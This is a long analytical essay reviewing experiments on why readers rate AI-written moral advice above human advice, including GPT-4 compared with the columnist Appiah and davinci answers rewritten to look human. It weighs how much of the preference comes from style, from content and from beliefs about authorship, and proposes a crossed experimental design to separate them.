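Carrasco-Farré (2024), in *Large Language Models are as persuasive as humans, but how?*, compared arguments by language models with arguments by people, using data from an experiment with 1,251 participants. He measured the complexity of each argument's vocabulary and grammar to estimate how much effort it takes to read, and also measured its emotional tone and use of moral language. The AI arguments were more complex and contained more moral language, but they were about as persuasive as the human ones.

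This result dates from the same spring as the GPT-4 experiment, and models have changed a great deal since. It still counts against the easy-prose explanation, because if readers simply rewarded text that was easy to process, the AI arguments should have persuaded fewer people than they did.

Complexity could still make a difference. The AI arguments might have been both harder to read and better argued, with the two differences cancelling out, or the extra moral language might have made up for the extra effort of reading them. Carrasco-Farré compared arguments as the models and the people had written them, so wording and reasons varied together, as they did in the GPT-4 experiment. The extra moral language could itself be style, content or both.

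Persuasion and perceived quality are also different outcomes. A reader can admire an argument but still reject its conclusion, or be persuaded by one they think is badly written. The readers of the robbery answers almost certainly disapproved of armed robbery already, so neither answer had much to persuade them of.

### What ten pairs of answers can support

A critic could test the title's claim on the original data by measuring a feature such as word length in each of the ten pairs and checking whether GPT-4 did best where its lead on that feature was largest. This would be worth doing, but ten pairs are very few. A correlation would have to reach about 0.63 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, and even at that value, plausible values for the true correlation would range from just above zero to about 0.90. Having 286 readers doesn't solve this, because there are still only ten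 pairs to compare.

The problem gets worse if the critic tries many features. If eight unrelated features have no real effect, the chance that at least one passes the 5% test by luck is about one in three. Sentence length, word length, vocabulary variety, readability, hedging, emotional tone, moral terms and total length already make eight, though several overlap. To be convincing, a critic would have to choose the feature in advance or test it again on new answers.

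Treating the answers as twenty separate texts doubles the number of data points but brings back the original confound. GPT-4's answers got higher ratings on the whole, so any feature that is more common in them will tend to correlate with the ratings, whether or not readers care about it. If GPT-4 used "Additionally" in every answer and the students never did, the word would predict ratings rather well, even if deleting it would not change them.

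Pairs in which the student's answer was longer than GPT-4's would be more informative. Aharoni and colleagues report that the longest student answer had 560 characters and GPT-4's longest had 467, so there was at least one such pair. If readers preferred the student's answer in that pair, that would slightly support length as an explanation. If they still preferred GPT-4's, length alone couldn't account for the preference. One pair wouldn't settle much, but a larger experiment could deliberately include many.

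Even a strong correlation wouldn't show that style was the cause, because answers with better reasons may also use longer words. A writer can object to harm in short words, but one who also discusses the victim's choices is likely to use the word "autonomy". Readers who cared only about the reasons would then seem to prefer long words. This is probably the best defense of the content explanation, and adjusting for word length could make the problem worse by removing part of the effect of better reasons.

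But this defence is limited, because GPT-4's reasons don't require such difficult prose. Its second sentence, about force, intimidation, safety and autonomy, scores about 33 for reading ease on its own. This plain version scores about 76 and keeps both of the rights that GPT-4 mentions: "The man uses force and threats against the passerby's life, and so he breaks the passerby's right to be safe and to run his own life." If readers liked it less than the original, the formal wording would be the likely cause. If they liked it as much or more, that would count against the impressive-prose explanation, at least for this answer.

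Seeming clever could also have earned an author credit for other good qualities, since readers who favoured GPT-4 on one quality tended to favour it on others. The researchers report a Cronbach's alpha of 0.824, a measure of how consistently answers to a set of questions vary together. With ten questions, that implies an average correlation of roughly 0.3 between any two. If formal prose created the first good impression, the "perceived moral superiority" in the paper's title would have begun as a judgment about the author's education. But a good argument could also have created that impression, and we can't tell which did from the correlation between the qualities.

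Changing the wording and measuring the effect on ratings is a better test than any of these correlations, and Garcia and colleagues did alter the wording of AI answers. Having a language model do the rewriting saves labour but can change more than the style. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) had language models use feedback from human experts to revise essays that people had written in 2021. Even when asked only to correct grammar, the models significantly altered the meaning.

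To measure this, Abdulhai and colleagues converted each essay into a list of numbers with a program that gives similar lists to texts with similar meanings. People's revisions moved the essays a short way in various directions, while the models' revisions moved them further and mostly in the same direction, to a region that no human-written essay had occupied. Such programs also respond to wording, so part of the movement may have been a change of style. Another finding is harder to attribute to wording because it concerns what the essays concluded. In an experiment with human writers, extensive use of a language model led to a nearly 70% increase in essays that stayed neutral on the question, though these people were writing with a model's help rather than asking it to fix their grammar.

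*The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025) reports that models largely preserve the core content of the texts they rewrite while making the writing styles more alike. It also gives a hint, based only on small differences between small correlations, that light edits preserve more than free rephrasing does. In the original texts, the use of words about sanctity had a correlation of 0.14 with a measure of loyalty. The correlation was 0.12 or 0.13 after three models corrected only syntax and grammar, and between 0.08 and 0.12 after they rephrased the texts more freely.

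The two sets of findings are compatible if "core content" means the subject and main conclusion. A rewrite can keep the subject and conclusion but drop an "unless" clause. That loss would be minor in many essays but serious in a moral answer.

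## Comparisons with a professional ethics columnist

The students in the experiment by Aharoni and colleagues were beginners, so readers may have preferred GPT-4's answers mainly because the human ones were poorly written. Comparing GPT-4 with a professional writer can test this, because the gap in ratings should shrink or vanish if poor writing caused it.

The difficulty is that a better writer may also give better reasons. Suppose the same readers rate the same AI answers against a student's and then against a columnist's. The AI's own rating cancels out, which leaves:

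gap with student − gap with columnist = Y(columnist style, columnist content) − Y(student style, student content)

If the gap between AI and human ratings shrinks when a columnist writes the human answers, the cause could be the columnist's prose or judgment. We learn more if the gap stays the same, because then better writing did not raise the human ratings, unless readers also liked the columnist's reasons less.

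*When AI Gives Advice* (2025) compares AI and human advice on well-being. In one small test, three co-authors ranked replies to 20 posts from a Reddit forum about self-discipline, giving 3 points to the best reply and 1 to the worst. GPT-4o averaged 2.72, the top-rated human comment 1.88 and a human comment at the 90th percentile 1.40. Using the top-rated comment instead of the 90th-percentile one therefore closed about a third of the gap with GPT-4o. But Reddit users may have voted for the top-rated comment because of its prose or its advice, so the result doesn't separate the two.

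### GPT-4o against The Ethicist

*AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT models with two kinds of human writer. One study used moral justifications from a representative sample of Americans. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 501 US adults rated these alongside explanations by the older GPT-3.5-turbo. The raters found the model's explanations slightly more morally correct, trustworthy and thoughtful.

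The other study compared GPT-4o's advice with Appiah's on 50 dilemmas, The Decoder reports. Dillion and colleagues describe GPT-4o's advice as "slightly" more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct.

The preference for AI answers therefore isn't limited to comparisons with amateurs. Appiah is a professor of philosophy and law who writes for a large readership every week, so clumsy writing is unlikely to explain why readers rated him lower. But the two studies can't show how much his skill narrowed the gap, because they used different models as well as different human writers. GPT-4o is stronger than GPT-3.5-turbo, which could have hidden some or all of the difference between Appiah and an ordinary American.

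GPT-4o had a reliable lead on four of the five qualities, but not on nuance. Nuance is probably the closest of the five to noticing what matters in a case, so this result counts slightly against the view that the model's reasons were better than Appiah's. But readers may have judged nuance by tone, since careful-sounding prose can seem nuanced without making fine distinctions.

The researchers also found that GPT-4o used more moral and more positive language than Appiah. According to The Decoder, this could explain some but not all of its higher ratings. The finding is only weak evidence that style mattered, because a positive phrase may just soften the tone or may convey the verdict that the person has done nothing wrong. Raters also often recognised the AI's text, so something in it remained distinctive.

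Meincke and colleagues also point out that the period covered by GPT-4o's training data partly overlaps with the columns in this study, so the model may have been trained on some of Appiah's replies. Such overlap is usually a concern because it can make a model look better than it is. Here it would also change what the preference means, because an answer that repeated Appiah's reasons in GPT-4o's prose would differ from his mainly in style.

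### Telling GPT-4 to write like Appiah

In *Can AI Provide Ethical Advice?*, Wharton School researchers Terwiesch and Meincke (2023) tried to remove the difference in style before anyone rated the advice. They took 20 dilemmas that The Ethicist published between May and August 2023 and used a version of GPT-4 from March of that year, so its training data could not have included Appiah's replies to them. They told it to write in the first person, in three or four long paragraphs, and gave it one of his replies to another reader as an example. They then revised these instructions until the answers matched his in length and paragraphing. GPT-4's answers averaged 323 words and Appiah's 343.

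If GPT-4 had imitated the columnist perfectly, the study would have included one of the missing combinations, AI content in human style. How much the study can show about the reasons for people's ratings therefore depends on how well GPT-4 imitated him. Terwiesch and Meincke adjusted their instructions only to match the format.

Their working paper includes Appiah's model reply about parents who plan to disinherit children who marry non-Jews, and one of GPT-4's answers, to a man who wonders whether to tell his spouse about a secret trust fund that pays him $25,000 a month. By a hand count, Appiah's reply has 337 words in 18 sentences, about 19 words each, and GPT-4's has 387 words in 14 sentences, about 28 words each. Appiah mixes long sentences with very short ones, such as "I fear that it is neither." GPT-4's shortest sentence has ten words. GPT-4 opens by announcing "an ethical quandary",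 while Appiah opens with rabbinical thought on inheritance. The replies concern different problems, so the comparison is rough, but GPT-4 does not sound much like Appiah here.

GPT-4's answer also has weaknesses in content. It includes the good point that the secret kept the spouse, a doctor with long hours, from making an informed choice about how hard to work. But it leaves out the man's statement that he had repeatedly told the spouse they didn't need to work. More seriously, it describes the secret as information he withheld, although he had also falsely claimed to work as a consultant. Lying is usually worse than keeping quiet, so an ethicist might be expected to mention the lie. Readers who care about reasons could mark the answer down for this omission, but those who read quickly may not notice it.

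### Three groups of judges

The judges were 100 people recruited online through Prolific, a class of Wharton MBA students, and a panel of academics and clergy. None of them knew where the advice came from. Some rated single answers, imagining the dilemma was their own, and others chose between the two answers. The ratings below come from the working paper, and the choices come from Meincke and colleagues' 2026 article.

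| Judges | Mean rating, Appiah | Mean rating, GPT-4 | Chose GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online participants | 5.05 | 5.06 | 59.6% |
| MBA students | 4.27 | 4.21 | 51.3% |
| Academics and clergy | 4.94 | 4.92 | 55.5% |

The ratings are almost identical in every group. Across all judges, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in average ratings runs from 0.26 points in Appiah's favour to 0.48 points in GPT-4's, on a seven-point scale. This rules out a large average advantage for either, but not a small one.

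The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected in *Scientific American* that people who read an answer quickly may have trouble accepting conclusions Appiah reached after long thought. The expert panel bears on this objection because the experts had more relevant training than the online participants and spent longer on each pair, about four minutes compared with just under three. They did not prefer Appiah's answers either.

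But the 110 choices came from only 11 experts, so their 55.5% is compatible with a true figure anywhere from about 34% to 75%. The panel therefore can't show whether ethicists share the online participants' preference, have the opposite one or have none.

The judges may not have stayed entirely blind. Terwiesch and Meincke report that MBA students and experts wrote to say they suspected some of the advice came from AI, although many found it hard to tell which. Such suspicions could affect ratings even when wrong. In *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert*, clinicians compared GPT-4's psychological advice with experts' advice in a Swedish newspaper. They could not tell the two apart, but they rated answers higher when they thought an expert had written them.

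### Before and after seeing the advice

Meincke and colleagues at Wharton then tested whether people would accept ethical advice from a machine once they had read some. Their preregistered study analysed responses from 642 online participants, each of whom saw five of the same 20 dilemmas. One group saw only the dilemmas and was asked whether they would rather have advice from a human expert or an AI such as ChatGPT; they chose the AI 27.4% of the time. A second group read both answers, correctly labelled, and chose GPT-4's 46.8% of the time. A third group read them without labels and chose GPT-4's 53.7% of the time.

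The figures of 27.4% and 46.8% come from different people answering different questions, so the increase does not show that people changed their minds after seeing good advice. Participants who saw only the dilemma said whose advice they would prefer to receive, while those who read the answers said which was more useful. Someone could find the machine's answer more useful and still want to hear from a person. The researchers acknowledge that the change of question may account for some of the increase.

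The effect of the labels is easier to interpret, because both groups who read the advice saw the same texts and answered the same question. Participants who saw labels rated Appiah's advice 0.28 points higher than GPT-4's. Those who saw no labels rated GPT-4's 0.11 points higher, a difference too small to be statistically reliable. Knowing the source therefore shifted the comparison by about 0.39 points in Appiah's favor, more than three times the gap without labels.

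The 53.7% majority could also easily have been an even split with another 20 columns. In the researchers' statistical model, the average preference for GPT-4 without labels was 0.17 on a log-odds scale, with a standard deviation of 0.62 between dilemmas. With only 20 dilemmas, that variation gives the average a standard error of about 0.62 ÷ √20 ≈ 0.14, before counting differences between readers.

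### Differences that a skilled writer doesn't remove

Length is the easiest remaining difference to deal with. Howe, Fay and colleagues (2023), in *ChatGPT's advice is perceived as better than that of professional advice columnists*, took five questions from each of ten advice columns, including The Ethicist, Miss Manners and Dear Abby. About 400 readers each saw one question with answers from the columnist and GPT-4. They judged GPT-4's answers more balanced, complete, empathetic and helpful, and better overall. GPT-4's answers averaged 281 words, and the columnists' averaged 142.

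The researchers then repeated the survey with about 400 new readers and told GPT-4 to keep each answer shorter than the columnist's. The answers now averaged 143 and 142 words, and GPT-4 still scored higher on every question. The published statistics imply that about 73% of readers thought its answer was better, so extra length can't be the whole explanation. Readers also didn't need to recognise the machine's answer to prefer it, since only 49% identified it correctly, about what they would achieve by guessing.

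The 73% is well above the 59.6% among Wharton's online participants. Howe and colleagues let GPT-4 write in its usual style, while the Wharton team told it to imitate Appiah. If readers like its usual style, the imitation would have lost it votes, which would support the style explanation. But the experiments also used different columnists, questions and readers. A better test would give the same readers GPT-4's answers to the same dilemmas, with and without the instruction to imitate Appiah, and check that the reasons stayed the same.

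Genre is harder to equalise than length. A newspaper column has to interest thousands of people who don't have the problem, while the judges imagined having it. Appiah's reply about inheritance includes an aside on what Maimonides, the medieval Jewish philosopher, would allow a rabbinical court to do. A subscriber may enjoy this, but someone deciding what to say to their mother may find it distracting. In the length-matched survey, GPT-4 did best on completeness, with about 77% of readers choosing its answer. It may have identified more considerations, or the columnists may have used some of their words to entertain.

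A columnist's personal voice could also raise or lower ratings. Regular readers of The Ethicist may like Appiah's learned manner, but only about a tenth of the online participants in the Wharton pilot read the column. Words such as "apostates", "codicil" and "suasion" may have put others off. Replacing students with an experienced, well-edited columnist therefore doesn't guarantee that raters will find the human prose more appealing.

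Directness seems to have helped Appiah on some questions. Meincke and colleagues found four dilemmas on which participants who had read the labelled advice were less likely to choose the AI than those who had seen only the dilemma. These included moving unattended beach gear and paying admission to a Confederate historical site. The researchers noticed that Appiah gave clear directions on these questions, while GPT-4 was more abstract. The difference could be one of style, but an answer that doesn't quite say what to do also lacks some of the content an advice-seeker wants.

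One of the four may have another explanation. If the dilemmas kept their numbers from the working paper, the largest reversal concerned the head of a college department wondering whether to use ChatGPT for administrative work. Readers who knew ChatGPT had written the advice may have thought it a poor judge of that question, however well it wrote.

### What a small gap supports

The results count against the idea that weak human writing fully explains the preference. GPT-4 led the students by roughly 57 to 43 on a typical question, and the Wharton judges overall chose it over Appiah by about the same margin. A professional would probably have done noticeably better than the students if their prose had been the main problem. The comparison is only suggestive, because the experiments used different tasks and the students' answers were the best of their class, with the grammar corrected.

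Meincke and colleagues say that their participants judged the advice and its delivery together, and they leave separating the two to future research. The results don't show that GPT-4 reasons as well as Appiah, because its prose could have made up for weaker reasons or lowered the ratings of stronger ones.

Appiah offered two explanations, which Terwiesch passed on to Knowledge at Wharton, the school's magazine, in 2026. One was that the AI is persuasive, which could be a matter of style. The other was that its broad training had led it to a "cultural average". This second explanation concerns content, but it doesn't support the view that the AI reasons better, because advice close to what most people already think will please most readers whether or not it is right.

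Terwiesch and Meincke had noticed a similar problem in their own measure, which averages ratings across readers and so penalises controversial advice. They suggest that someone facing a dilemma might do better with two answers, one rated 1 and the other 7, than with a single conventional answer rated 5. The pair averages only 4, but the person can ignore the answer that doesn't help.

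## AI answers rewritten to look human

When Terwiesch and Meincke told GPT-4 to imitate a columnist, the instruction could have affected both its reasons and its style, because the model produced them together. An alternative is to take answers a model has already written and change only their style. If readers then like them less, the original style presumably helped. Garcia and colleagues did this with one set of AI answers in an experiment on moral dilemmas, run in 2024 and published in August 2026. In the notation used earlier, their rewritten answers approximate Y(human style, AI content), one of the missing combinations.

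### Sixty scenarios and three sets of answers

The researchers took 60 scenarios of three kinds from a 2004 study by the psychologist Joshua Greene and colleagues. The non-moral scenarios involve decisions such as whether to wait for a promotion before buying a computer. The impersonal moral ones involve harm at a distance, such as diverting a runaway boxcar away from five people and towards one. The personal moral ones involve direct harm, such as pushing someone off a bridge to stop the boxcar.

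Thirty people answered the scenarios with a yes or no and a short justification. Two OpenAI models from the GPT-3.5 family, davinci-002 and the more advanced davinci-003, each answered every scenario 30 times. After discarding answers without a clear verdict, the researchers had one set of 3,542 answers by people and davinci-002, and another of 3,420 by people and davinci-003.

For the third set, the researchers "humanised" davinci-002's justifications by having davinci-003 rewrite them. They told it to keep the same meaning and ideas, use simple language, avoid abstract concepts, stay under 120 characters and make occasional spelling mistakes. They also gave it three randomly chosen human justifications as examples of phrasing and length. The model made too many mistakes, so the researchers corrected about a fifth of them. The AI answers then no longer differed reliably from the human ones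 in length or number of typos.

A new group of 230 readers, mostly in the UK, each judged 45 or 46 answers from one of the three sets. For each answer, they guessed whether a person or an AI had written it and said whether they agreed with the verdict and with the justification. Agreeing with both scored 1, agreeing with one scored 0.5, and agreeing with neither scored 0.

Each answer had exactly one reader, so a few unusually good or bad answers can't decide the result. This is an advantage over the experiment by Aharoni and colleagues, in which everyone read the same twenty texts.

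### The change in personal dilemmas

Rewriting the AI answers to look human made them harder to recognise in all three types of scenario. In personal dilemmas, it also seems to have removed the preference for AI. Each t-value in the table is the average difference in agreement divided by its standard error, and a difference is usually considered reliable if its t-value is above about 2.

| AI answers in the set | Source identified correctly | Agreement in personal dilemmas |
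|---|---|---|
| davinci-002 | 64% | Leaned towards AI, not reliably (t = 1.92) |
| davinci-003 | 71% | Leaned towards AI (t = 4.15) |
| davinci-002, humanised | Below 60% | Roughly neutral (t = 0.94) |

The difference between the three sets in personal dilemmas was reliable, with F(2, 227) = 7.32 and η² = 0.06. F compares the variation between the groups' averages with the variation among readers within each group. η², or eta squared, is the share of all the variation that lies between the groups, and it follows from F:

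η² = (2 × 7.32) ÷ (2 × 7.32 + 227) ≈ 0.06

The set of answers readers had seen was associated with 6% of the variation in how far they leaned towards human or AI answers. This doesn't mean that wording accounts for 6% of the preference for AI. The other 94% includes differences in readers' moral views and in which answers they happened to see, and neither explains why AI answers did better on average. Each reader also judged only a few AI answers to personal dilemmas, so individual scores were noisy, which lowers this percentage (η²) even if the average effect is large.

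To find out how much of the preference came from wording, we need to compare davinci-002's answers before and after rewriting. But the F-test compares three sets of answers, and nobody rewrote the answers from davinci-003, the model with the clear lead, to look human.

We can estimate the missing comparison from the published figures. Dividing a t-value by the square root of the number of readers gives the average lean in standard deviations, which is 0.48 towards AI for davinci-003 and 0.22 for davinci-002. If readers' scores were about equally spread in the three groups, an F of 7.32 implies that readers of the humanised answers leaned about 0.14 towards the human side, which fits the neutral result in the table.

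The drop from davinci-002 to its humanised version is about 0.36, with a t-value of about 2.2. This is just above the usual significance threshold, but below the roughly 2.4 needed to allow for testing three types of scenario. The difference between davinci-003 and the humanised answers is much clearer, with a t-value of about 3.8, but those two sets of answers differ in both model and wording.

Humanising the answers removed all of davinci-002's measured lead, but that lead was so small that it may have been due to chance. The result is therefore weak evidence that wording contributed to the preference, and we can't use it to estimate how much.

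The researchers found the effect in personal dilemmas only after changing their analysis, which is another reason for caution. In a 2024 preprint, they combined the three types of scenario and found no reliable change in agreement (F = 2.55, p = 0.07). They separated the types for the journal version. They had not registered any of their analyses in advance, so the effect needs to be repeated in a new experiment.

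Agreement did not change reliably in the other scenarios. On non-moral questions, readers had agreed more with people than with the AI, and humanising the AI's answers didn't narrow that gap. So the length of the answers and their lack of typos probably weren't why readers agreed with them less.

### Agreement with the verdict

Davinci-003's lead could also have come from its verdicts, since half of the agreement score depends on the yes-or-no answer. It was less likely than the human writers to approve of harming someone directly to save others, and readers often rejected such harm too.

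Suppose 80% of readers think pushing the man off the bridge is wrong. If the model always answers that it is wrong, readers agree with its verdict 80% of the time. If 70% of the human writers answer that it is wrong and 30% that it is acceptable, readers agree with the human verdicts 62% of the time (0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 20%). Agreement with the model's verdicts would be 18 percentage points higher even if its reasons and prose were no better than the human writers'.

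These numbers are invented, but Garcia and colleagues acknowledge that they did not classify answers by moral outlook, which makes the effects of outlook and language hard to separate. Reporting agreement with the justification separately, and only for answers with the same verdict, would help.

Humanising was meant to leave verdicts unchanged, so comparing davinci-002's original answers with the rewritten versions is the experiment's best test of how wording affects ratings, although the result is uncertain.

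### Which cues readers used

The researchers also tested which features of an answer predicted readers' guesses about its source and their agreement with it.

| Feature of the answer | Guess about the source | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Greater length | AI | No reliable link |
| Typos | Human | No reliable link |
| First-person pronouns | Human | A link only in the humanised set |
| Cost-benefit words such as "lives" and "save" | AI, especially in the humanised set | Less agreement |

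Typos are the clearest case of style, since misspelling a reason doesn't change it. They were also misleading in the humanised set, because readers still took them as a sign of a human writer even though the AI answers now contained about as many as the human ones. Length can be either style or content.

First-person pronouns are usually a matter of style. "I think pushing him is wrong" and "pushing him is wrong" express the same verdict. But "I couldn't live with myself" gives a reason, the effect on the person who acts, that would probably be lost if the sentence were rewritten without the pronoun. The instructions for humanising the AI answers didn't mention first-person pronouns, which remained a strong clue to human authorship after the rewriting.

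Cost-benefit words are mostly part of an answer's content. The phrase "five lives", for example, gives a reason that bears on the verdict, and replacing it with a synonym would leave that reason in place. Readers might therefore have disagreed with the argument for saving more lives rather than with its wording.

The words may not have caused the disagreement. Garcia and colleagues identified them using a program trained to predict agreement from an answer's vocabulary. Words such as "deaths" are common in answers to personal dilemmas, where people are least likely to approve of the proposed act, so they may have predicted disagreement only because they indicated the type of scenario. "Murder" predicted agreement, but it too is more than a choice of vocabulary, because calling a killing murder condemns it.

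The vocabulary also only weakly predicted agreement. In the preprint, a similar program predicted agreement correctly 63% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing.

The journal article's abstract says that length, typos and pronouns influenced both detection and agreement. In the results, these features clearly affected whether readers thought a machine had written an answer, but there is little sign that they affected whether readers agreed with it.

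### Belief about the source

Readers agreed less with answers they believed an AI had written. This was true in all three types of scenario when the researchers combined the two original sets, and also in the humanised set. In personal dilemmas, readers tended to agree more with the AI's answers even though they agreed less with answers they thought an AI had written.

Belief about the source is a third factor alongside style and content, and it can hide an effect of style. When half the answers come from each source, the accuracy of readers' guesses shows how much more often they suspect AI answers than human ones:

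difference in suspicion = 2 × accuracy − 1

For davinci-002, with 64% accuracy, the difference is 28 percentage points. Suppose polished prose raises agreement by 4 points if readers' beliefs about the source stay the same, but thinking an AI wrote an answer lowers agreement by 15 points. If readers recognize the AI by its polish, the extra suspicion lowers agreement by 0.28 × 15 ≈ 4 points. The two effects cancel out, and an experimenter would wrongly conclude that readers don't care about polish.

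Something like this could explain why length did not predict agreement. Longer answers looked more like AI, which should have reduced agreement somewhat. Either this effect was too small to detect, or readers also liked something about the longer answers, such as extra reasons or a more thorough tone.

By the same arithmetic, accuracy below 60% means that the difference in suspicion fell from 28 points to less than 20 for the humanised answers. In personal dilemmas, agreement with these answers seems to have fallen, although it should have risen if only belief about authorship mattered, because fewer readers suspected them. So the rewriting must have removed something readers valued, and the loss may have been slightly larger than the ratings suggest.

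It is less clear how much readers' beliefs about who wrote an answer affect their agreement with it, because the readers formed those beliefs themselves. They may have disagreed with an answer because they thought a machine wrote it, or guessed that a machine wrote it because they disagreed. An experiment on short stories by the psychologists Deena Weisberg and Sydney Sears suggests that both can happen. According to Watson's *ChatGPT schreibt für viele die fesselnderen Kurzgeschichten*, about 1,700 people read stories with author labels that were wrong half the time, and they gave the highest ratings to ChatGPT's stories when they thought a person had written them. Because the researchers chose the labels, belief must have affected the ratings. But Weisberg also suspects that readers without labels preferred ChatGPT's stories and therefore assumed a person had written them.

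Readers' guesses were also partly correct, so grouping answers by believed source partly groups them by true source. On non-moral questions, readers agreed more with the answers humans had actually written, which may explain some of the apparent bias against AI. It can't explain the result for personal dilemmas, where readers leaned towards the AI's answers but still agreed less with those they attributed to AI. The Wharton experiment with correctly labelled and unlabelled advice also supports a real effect of belief, since both groups read the same texts and the labels helped Appiah.

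Researchers who want to measure the effect of style should collect ratings before they mention AI. Garcia and colleagues told readers at the start that some answers came from AI, and paid them a small bonus for each correct guess about the source. This encouraged people to look for signs of AI in every answer while deciding whether they agreed with it. Aharoni and colleagues avoided this by asking for all the ratings first.

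Readers may now suspect AI even when researchers don't mention it. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) studies Amazon reviews in which customers accuse books of being machine-written. Researchers can ask people at the end whether they suspected AI while reading, but those who disliked an answer may be more likely to say yes. If so, excluding them would make the AI look better than it was.

### How much length gives away

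Garcia and colleagues changed length, vocabulary and spelling together, so their experiment can't show how much each change contributed to detection. A 2026 study by Sophie Körner and colleagues at Johannes Gutenberg University Mainz gives some idea of length's role. According to Nautilus' *We Attribute Personalities to Chatbots, Even When We Know Better* (2026), 70 people and seven chatbots wrote short descriptions of themselves in German, and ten human judges guessed whether a person or a chatbot had written each one.

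The judges were right 83% of the time. According to Asharq Al-Awsat's *هل يمتلك الذكاء الاصطناعي شخصية؟*, eight of the ten said that length had made them suspect AI, and the AI texts were noticeably longer. Accuracy fell to 74% on a subset of texts that were closer in length. Guessing would give 50%, so the judges' margin over chance was about a quarter smaller on those texts, at 24 points instead of 33.

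Körner and colleagues selected texts instead of rewriting them, so they could not have changed any meanings by accident. But the shorter AI texts may have differed from the longer ones in other ways that made them harder to recognise. This is less likely because six language models also judged the texts and their accuracy hardly changed (from 66.9% to 67.4%), which suggests that the subset wasn't harder in general.

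The study had only ten human judges, and people describe themselves differently from how they argue about a moral dilemma. It also measured whether readers could recognise AI, not whether they preferred it. It is relevant here because length can affect a rating indirectly if readers use it to identify the author as a machine, even if they have no preference for long or short answers.

### What the rewriting may have removed

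The instructions for humanising the answers conflict with each other. The model must keep the same ideas but avoid abstract concepts, although many moral reasons are abstract. It must also stay within 120 characters, which leaves little room for a second reason.

One of davinci-002's original answers concerns a parent who could kill their oldest son to save the rest of the family. The answer, which is over 300 characters long, says that killing is never appropriate, that human life is inherently valuable, and that "no one should be asked" to decide whom to sacrifice. A humanised version might read "killing your son is never ok, evry life matters". This keeps the verdict and two of the reasons but drops the objection to forcing such a choice on anyone. If a reader liked the shorter answer less, the reason could be the loss of that objection rather than the loss of formal prose.

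Garcia and colleagues report checking the length and typos of the rewritten answers, but not whether they still gave the same reasons. Rewriting a text to look human can change its meaning, as research described in The Decoder's *Making AI sound human comes at the cost of meaning, researchers show* suggests. If the rewriting removed good reasons, the fall in agreement overstates the effect of style. Researchers could check this by having people who don't know the experiment's purpose list the reasons in each answer before and after rewriting, then comparing ratings only where the lists match.

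The effect of style could also be larger than the experiment suggests. Davinci-002 came from an early generation of models, and readers had no reliable preference for its answers. Current models write more polished prose, so rewriting their answers in plain, misspelt English would probably reduce their appeal more. But they may also give better reasons, which would remain after the rewriting. Garcia and colleagues describe their results as a snapshot of one generation of models, and say that both the preference for AI answers and the bias against answers believed to be from AI need testing again on newer models.

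Newer models aren't necessarily harder to recognise. Davinci-003 was easier to detect than davinci-002, and the researchers describe it as more pedantic and repetitive. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a review of research on detection, lists several recent experiments in which people could not tell AI from human text, and one in which German university lecturers did slightly better than chance. Experience with AI also helps. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* cites research in which people who used language models daily for writing recognised AI-written non-fiction with high accuracy.

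The same AI answers could do well with readers who rarely use AI and worse with those who recognise its style, even if both groups think equally highly of the reasons. If readers can only guess at the source, they are right 50% of the time, and they suspect human answers of being AI-written as often as AI answers. A bias against AI would then affect human and AI answers about equally, so it would no longer hide much of the effect of style.

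## Exchanging style and content between human and AI answers

Garcia and colleagues rewrote AI answers to look human but did not rewrite human answers to look like AI. In a crossed design, researchers do both, and readers rate human and AI content in each style. Researchers can then compare answers that differ only in style or only in content. The comparison works only if the rewriting changes nothing but the style.

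### Making four answers out of two

Researchers first reduce each answer to its content by listing the verdict, every reason and any condition that limits the verdict. The student's answer about the gunpoint robbery might reduce to the verdict "wrong" and three reasons: the robber hurt an innocent man, the harm was great whether or not he fired, and his motive was bad from the start. GPT-4's answer might reduce to the same verdict and four reasons: the robber threatened the passerby's life, he violated a right to safety, he overrode the man's choices, and the drug money would do further harm.

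Making the lists takes judgement, since someone has to decide whether "right to safety" adds anything to the threat to the man's life. Two people should therefore make the lists independently and agree on rules for such cases before anyone sees a rating.

Writers then turn each list into prose in both styles. The student's reasons in GPT-4's style might read: "This act is wrong. The man caused an innocent person considerable distress, irrespective of whether he discharged the weapon. Additionally, his intentions were objectionable from the outset." GPT-4's reasons in the student's style might read: "It was wrong because he threatened a man's life and gave him no say in what happened, and the money just keeps him hooked and hurts more people."

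Both rewrites change the content. The student said only that the robbery "affected" the victim, and the rewrite's "distress" is more precise. The plain version of GPT-4's answer omits the right to safety. To catch such changes, coders who don't know where the texts came from should list the verdict, reasons and conditions in each finished text. If their list differs from the list for the original, the writer tries again. If no faithful version is possible, the researchers should drop that dilemma from all four combinations so that the averages cover the same dilemmas.

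*Mind the Style Gap* (2025), a paper on methods for evaluating rewritten text, describes a simpler check. Paid raters scored how well a rewritten sentence preserved the original content and, separately, how well it achieved the intended change of style. Both scores are necessary because a rewrite that changes nothing would get a perfect content score. But a five-point content score is too coarse for moral answers, where losing one "unless" can matter more than losing several adjectives.

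Finally, readers rate the answers. Each reader should see only one of the four versions for any dilemma, since someone who saw the same reasons twice would notice what had changed. With 20 dilemmas, a reader could see five in each version, and other readers would see the same dilemmas in the other versions.

### Dividing an invented gap

Suppose the experiment produced these average ratings on a seven-point scale. The numbers are invented.

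| | Human style | AI style |
|---|---|---|
| Human content | 4.0 | 4.8 |
| AI content | 4.3 | 5.4 |

An ordinary comparison would include only the 4.0 and the 5.4, a gap of 1.4 points. The other two numbers make it possible to divide that gap:

average style effect = [(4.8 − 4.0) + (5.4 − 4.3)] ÷ 2 = (0.8 + 1.1) ÷ 2 = 0.95

average content effect = [(4.3 − 4.0) + (5.4 − 4.8)] ÷ 2 = (0.3 + 0.6) ÷ 2 = 0.45

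The two effects add up to 1.4 points, so style accounts for about 68% of the gap on average. But AI style adds 1.1 points to the AI's content and only 0.8 to the human's, a difference of 0.3 that statisticians call an interaction. This may be because readers notice good reasons more easily in polished prose.

Because style and content interact, style's share of the 1.4-point gap depends on which we change first. If we start from the human answer and change style first, style contributes 0.8 points (57%), compared with 1.1 points (79%) if we change content first. The 68% figure is the average of these two shares. Averaging is reasonable, but researchers should publish all four means so that readers can see the range.

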